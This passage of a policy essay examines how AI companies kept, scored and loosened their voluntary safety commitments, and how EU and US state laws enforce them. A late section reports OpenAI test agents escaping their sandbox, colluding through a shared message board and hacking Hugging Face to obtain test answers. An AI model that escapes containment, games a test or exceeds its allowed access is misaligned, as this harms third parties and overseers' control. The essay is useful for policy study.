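The best-known complaints have been about reports on particular models. Companies usually release a new model with a model card or system card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and safety test results.

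Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company explained that the first release had been experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

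In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI already had more capable models, so this was defensible under the Seoul text's definition. The release also shows how much that definition leaves to the company, and a weaker or cheaper model can still reach very many users.

xAI's case was harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues note, it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card in August, on the same day as the final version of its framework.

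The Seoul text does not clearly forbid any of these delays. Signatories must assess a model's risks before deploying it, but they do not have to publish the assessment by then. They must also report publicly on capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline and does not require a separate document for each model. Google could therefore have published later than its critics wanted and still have complied.

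The critics still have a point. A company's tests are meant to inform the decision to release a model, and a report published weeks later comes too late to help outsiders question that decision. Without a report, the public has only the company's word that it tested the model at all. A regulator or standing committee could have settled the question by asking Google for its test records from March, but no such body exists, so each side kept its own interpretation.

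### A score for the White House promises

The White House's voluntary AI commitments, which preceded the Seoul commitments, give some idea of what careful scoring can achieve. Seven AI companies accepted the eight White House commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended them to stay in force until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Much of the Seoul text's list of good practices repeats these commitments.

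The 2025 conference paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. It divided them into 30 indicators, each an extract from the original text, such as "Insider threat detection program". A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the words required, and none otherwise. The researchers used only what companies had released by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

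Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, then discussed their disagreements with the others. Before that discussion, they agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Since the scores were yes or no and split about evenly, two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording and uncertainty about how it applied to each company. If two people who have studied the text and seen the same documents disagree a quarter of the time, a company can easily believe in good faith that it has complied.

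OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 54% in the paper's summary and 53.3% in its results.

Four of the indicators concerned marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Eight of the companies made no models that generate images or sound, but they seem to have received all four points each anyway, which inflates the average. Without those 32 points, it drops from 53.3% to 50%.

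The weakest result was for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and nobody earned all three. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this commitment, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.)

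Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do for marketing reasons, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues think that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the higher scores partly reflect what those companies would have done without the White House commitments, which is the problem that Downs and colleagues raised about treaties.

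### What public documents can show

Published documents are good evidence of compliance when the promise was to publish something, since anyone can check whether Mistral has a framework on its website. They are weaker evidence of what a company does internally. Meta scored zero on protecting weights, but it may have good security that it doesn't describe, and detailed descriptions could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that most companies could disclose more without weakening security, since each indicator had been met by at least one company.

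Stelling and colleagues warn that their method overrates companies that write detailed commitments and don't follow them, and underrates those that do more than they write down. They scored whether a framework contained a given process without judging whether the process was any good, so a company could receive full marks for setting thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model.

Asking the companies doesn't solve the problem. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute had recorded the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. It based the entry for Anthropic on the company's answers to a survey. An outside auditor with access to internal records could check such answers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 six companies,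 including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed a new White House accord that focuses partly on independent audits.

The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is the hardest to check from outside. If a company abandons a model during training because of its risks, the public may never hear about it. A restricted release is more visible. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have done the same if it hadn't signed the Seoul commitments.

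Outsiders can follow the wording of each company's pledge to stop. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

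## How AI companies changed their own safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments have never changed, but each signatory can rewrite the framework it uses to carry them out. Anthropic's website lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to July 2026, so the company revised the policy eight times in under three years. The World Medical Association took sixty years to revise the Declaration of Helsinki eight times.

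Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide. The companies have tended to announce a new version on the day they adopt it, so the public can comment only afterwards. METR compared the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and noted that all three allowed for updates as understanding of the risks improved and mentioned exploring oversight by boards or third parties.

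### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic built its 2023 policy on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped these into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eight months later, it made much the same commitment when it signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with unmanageable risks.

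When Anthropic first revised its policy, in October 2024, it published a list of ways it had fallen short of the original. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin in scale that the policy required as an early warning, and Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. The account was candid, but Anthropic also relaxed the deadline it had missed, extending the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

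A smaller change in May 2025 raises the same problem, because Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in the month it first had to meet it. The company activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including a security standard against the theft of its models. It also amended a footnote listing the people the standard did not have to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been realistic, since such people are very hard to stop.

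### Dropping the commitment to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later the company announced version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that took effect the same day.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer committed to pause on its own if its safeguards were not ready. It separated the measures it planned to take whatever others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals, grade its own progress, and issue a risk report every three to six months, with outside review of the reports in some circumstances. An appendix contains separate commitments related to competitors.

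Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its framework. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before the trial finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so a company that crossed a threshold could not expect governments to respond. Third, one company might be unable to provide the higher safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described its top security standard, aimed at the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easy definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

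An executive gave *TIME* a blunter reason. As Semafor reported, he or she saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz reported that many people who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Other critics objected that Anthropic had never made the old pledge conditional on what competitors did, though it could easily have done so.

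Anthropic replied that it had always meant the policy to be a "living document". In version 3.1, issued in April, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That doesn't really answer the objection, because every company is free to pause, and the old commitment was valuable because Anthropic had given up its freedom to continue without pausing.

The three reasons also don't all support the same change. If thresholds are ambiguous, a company can keep the pause and write better thresholds, or let an outside body decide doubtful cases. The impossibility of the highest safeguards is a better reason to drop the pause, but only for someone who already accepts that a company should keep building a model it can't make safe. Whether it should depends on what its competitors would do in the meantime, which Anthropic can only guess.

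The nonbinding goals have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February with a deadline of January 2027, to build an internal method that finds ways around its safeguards better than all the outsiders it paid to look for them. The company met the goal in October 2026. The work was worthwhile, though Anthropic chose the goal, the deadline and the test of success.

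### OpenAI's adjustment provision

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

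If a competitor released an unfiltered model that gave novices real help with biological weapons, OpenAI could argue that releasing its own model with a weaker filter would add little risk, because anyone who wants that help could already get it. That might be true, but a third company with a similar clause could then reason in the same way. Measuring risk against competitors' models has the same weakness.

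Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. It also reported that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation, which the old framework required, voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a forum for AI safety researchers, concluded that the document was not much of a commitment because OpenAI had not specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI had also not yet worked out how to respond to the highest level of danger.

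In OpenAI's defence, it announced the exception before using it and promised to disclose any use. Anthropic's critics would have had less to complain about in 2026 if the company's 2023 policy had contained a similar clause.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. It can therefore loosen those practices without necessarily changing the document it wrote for regulators.

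### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has mostly expanded its framework. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* summarises the first version, from May 2024, which set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological risk, cyberattacks and AI research. The company issued version 2.0 in February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, adding measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), three of the company's leaders, announced version 3.0 that September and said it covered more kinds of risk and refined how the company assesses them.

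In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework required stronger security against misuse, including against insiders and well-resourced criminal or political groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, called the update an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin. The company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

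xAI finalised its draft in August 2025, and Meta's pledge to stop was among those that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaker or gone.

The revisions at the three companies with the longest records went in both directions.

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test models every three months | Test every six months | Looser |
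| OpenAI, April 2025 | No allowance for what rivals do | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | No commitment to pause alone; public goals and risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
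| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Lower security standard for misuse risks | Added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups | Stricter |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The company selects outside reviewers | The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and can request a review | Stricter |

The evidence therefore only partly supports the prediction that adopters who control a text will weaken it and remain committed to it. The three companies loosened most of the rules that could have delayed a model, and none has withdrawn from the Seoul commitments. But they also accepted new disclosure, security and review duties, which are expensive but rarely stop a release.

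### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to test it.

The threshold changed during 2026. In February, Anthropic defined it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, the company chose overall progress, which is probably harder to double than productivity because research also depends on computing power. Anthropic said the revision did not significantly change the substance.

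The version in force from July also used a different baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic now compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Unless progress from 2018 to 2024 was perfectly even, its fastest stretch was faster than its average, so this test is probably harder to meet as well. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and likely that the trend will lead to more. However, Anthropic can meet the threshold by either expecting or observing a doubling. A second way to meet it, a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, was not at issue in November.

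Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it disclosed these developments in filings to investors. In the first, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

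These positions are compatible, since one concerned a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. The news may have appeared in a filing because American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such documents.

METR had published two reviews on 5 November, after Anthropic gave it access to private data. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)* covers the company's public report from August, in which Anthropic wrote that AI-related indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. At that rate, a year of research yields 1.97 years of ordinary progress, just under the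 doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as a threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The second review, *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026 (2026)*, found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3, so a year's work might have been worth between 16 months and three years at the earlier pace. That range is too wide for measurement to settle whether the figure was 1.97 or 2, and Anthropic's decision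 to rely on expectation was more cautious than waiting for proof.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. The withheld material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its determination partly on such forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check its conclusion.

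The policy did not require a pause. At the threshold, Anthropic planned to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also planned ambitious security research, systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports open to external review. The plans included an internal search for ways round its safeguards, the goal it had completed in October. Anthropic recommended more demanding measures for the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

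The outcome under the old policy might have been quite different. Since March 2025, Anthropic had listed a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development among the thresholds that called for safeguards beyond ASL-3, and it had promised to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards. The old definition differed from the new one, so it is uncertain whether the company would have crossed that threshold. If it had, it would have had to pause, meet standards it had only partly defined, or rewrite the policy under much more public pressure than in February.

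### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also said it had lobbied for self-serving regulation and "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers' announcement cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause.

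The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The share sale raised over $81 billion, so the statement evidently did not deter investors.

"Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic explained at length the same day, but it fits the November determination better. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the charge of racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan was self-improving AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. But some of the accusers had competing interests. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, was advising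 xAI on safety in 2025, and one of xAI's co-founders also signed. The statement criticized only Anthropic, although OpenAI had loosened its framework too. The signatories said they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's approach that month in a general essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which was not a direct reply. Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits would be great, and that it was possible to build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He accepted that the industry needed to slow down, and proposed legislation that would include outside testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on self-improving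 AI. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily.

This answers the charge of recklessness better than the charge about pledges. Critics complained that Anthropic had replaced a rule with its own judgement, and its promise to stop if it changed its mind also depends on that judgement.

### What binds a company to its own rule

Anthropic's experience up to 2025 suggests that a safety rule can influence a company that is free to cancel it. The company credits its policy with pushing it to develop filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and with making safeguards a condition of release. It might have built some of these safeguards anyway, but employees could appeal to a written rule, and Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches that forbids retaliation. It also publishes old versions and marked-up changes, so anyone can see what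 it has withdrawn. These things made the policy harder to break and embarrassing to weaken. They were enough to sustain the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic found manageable, but not a promise that could have halted its main business.

There is a serious case for letting companies change their rules when the risks are poorly known. In 2023 the models were essentially chat programs, and Anthropic was trying to write tests for systems several generations away. Some of what it wrote, such as the sixfold margin, proved impossible to measure. A company that couldn't revise such a rule would have to obey it pointlessly or ignore it, and might then write only vague ones. Firm rules can also discourage companies from making clear promises. Anthropic made one of the clearest in the industry and took much of the criticism for withdrawing it, so a competitor might reasonably decide to promise less.

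But this argument supports changing tests and thresholds as knowledge improves more than it supports letting the company decide alone, and without notice, to remove the consequence of crossing a threshold. A notice period would have preserved most of the flexibility. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to wait six months before any loosening took effect, the February rewrite would have come into force on 24 August 2026. The commitment to pause would still have applied on 15 July, by which time METR thinks the company may have crossed its threshold. It would be difficult to decide which changes count as loosening, since Anthropic described the 2025 footnote as minor.

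Another option is to require an outsider's consent. Anthropic's closest equivalent to such an outsider is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has been able to request external reviews of risk reports since April 2026. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research under a separate arrangement with the company.

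## The European Union's code of practice and American state laws

Anthropic and OpenAI could loosen their frameworks in 2025 and 2026 because they didn't need any outsider's approval. In the same period, the European Union and several American states attached legal penalties to some of the promises in such frameworks.

### Duties in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the Union, wherever it is based. The company must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than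 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

The Act describes the duties in a few sentences, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a company to write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and report on each model. The company must consider four risks, none of which the Seoul text names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

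Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's obligations whether or not they sign. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and persuade the Commission that they are good enough. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

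Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. About a thousand participants, from AI companies to campaign groups, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline, and the Commission approved it in August.

The companies took part in the drafting but had no vote, and the AI Office is responsible for reviewing the code. A signatory that dislikes a revision can leave, as the American banks left their climate alliance, but it would still have to obey the Act. Companies can rely on the code only until European standards bodies produce formal standards to replace it.

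### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and all eight had also signed the Seoul commitments. The list also included several small European firms but no Chinese companies.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. If the code did go far beyond the Act, Meta could comply with the law more cheaply by its own method, though it would have to defend that method to the AI Office. The AI Office also gave signatories some leniency, saying that for the first year it would treat those that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith.

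xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. It therefore has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

xAI's choice says something about cost. It had been one of the slower companies to publish a framework and a report on Grok 4, yet it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the one that might have limited its training data. The safety chapter probably asked for little that xAI had not already promised in Seoul, at least on paper.

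### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to fine suppliers of general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the suppliers' duties took effect. Suppliers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not the date for general-purpose models. In a July legal commentary, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) still expected European enforcement to begin soon.

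Four months is too short to judge the new powers. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, so even a case opened on the first day would probably still be under way in December. The best evidence of the code's effect so far is what companies did before the power to fine them took effect.

### California's law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A year earlier he had vetoed a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

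SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that built an equally capable model with less computation could fall outside the law.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can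 seek penalties.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, but each company still decides what to promise. A company that commits to pausing under certain conditions could face a penalty if it does not pause, while a company that promises only to "consider" pausing probably could not. This resembles an undated reference in medical law, except that the regulated company writes the text the law refers to.

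A company can also change that text. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The law does not define a material modification, and the state does not have to approve one. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would have met this requirement, because the company explained it on the day it took effect.

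New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The legislature amended it early in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| | European Union | California | New York |
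|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the main duties | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Size of company | Any | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
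| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, the maximum Californian penalty is 0.001% of revenue. A state would have to prove thousands of violations to match the European maximum, so the American penalties probably matter more for the publicity than for the money.

### Attempts to override the states

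In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed the proposal in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out of the final bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress replace state rules with a national standard. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* mentions a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require developers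 of leading models to disclose risks. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI statute in September, when Mission Local reviewed the state's law.

SB 53 provides for a federal alternative on one point, incident reporting. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's, which a company could then follow instead.

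OpenAI had wanted a much broader substitution. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European code or agreed to testing by a federal agency. Had California agreed, the European code would have become a rival standard to SB 53. In a personal blog post, *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds objected that the code mostly sends information to regulators and customers and treats public disclosure as optional. That is a fair description of the safety chapter, which requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks only where this helps to assess or reduce risk.

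### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps without supervision. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, so its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents used an unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

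The incident exposed a gap in the state laws. Arnold and Llerena observe that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical terms, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and nobody had been hurt. The fourth has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring;
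- this happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour; and
- it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Whether the first condition holds is debatable. The agents evaded restrictions, but they may only have been using every available means to finish the task. The second probably holds, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and not for escape. Arnold and Llerena consider the third the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited damage falls far short of mass casualties. They also point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until they have the information that a report is supposed to supply.

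California officials reached the same result. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The European code sets a lower threshold. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is injured. It is less certain whether the code covers an incident during internal testing in the United States.

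The public therefore learned the details mainly because OpenAI chose to release them. The company let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But they looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They had also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

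### The lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

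The lawsuit does not directly test SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are both much older and apply to every industry. The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and misled people by saying it monitored its tests and ran them in secure sandboxes. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

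The state may have chosen the older laws because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and the state's emergency office had said the hack fell below the reporting threshold. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold, so the state needs to show only that the company's statements were likely to mislead. But the duty to report is separate from the duty to follow a published framework, and the emergency office's view does not settle whether OpenAI broke the second. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53.

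The state wants a court order, repayment of profits and $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the penalty could reach billions of dollars.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that faces "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models. If so, it is more a reason to sue the others too than a defence against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. Four days before the state sued, four campaign groups had filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic,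 Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. One of them, Public Citizen, had opposed the AZT trials and the FDA's break with the Declaration of Helsinki.

If California wins, a company's public statements about safety will be enforceable in the state whether or not a frontier AI law covers them. That would strengthen voluntary promises but also give companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones. SB 53 only partly limits that incentive, because it requires large developers to publish a framework but does not require the framework to be specific.

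### Whether the hooks changed anything

Most of the large AI developers that signed the European code already had safety frameworks, and so did most of those that SB 53 covers. Most of the small European signatories build no frontier models, so the safety chapter does not apply to them. Lawfare, a legal news site, judged that the Californian law formalised what Anthropic and a few others already did but forced companies such as xAI to be more open. High compliance may therefore be weak evidence that the rules changed behaviour, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

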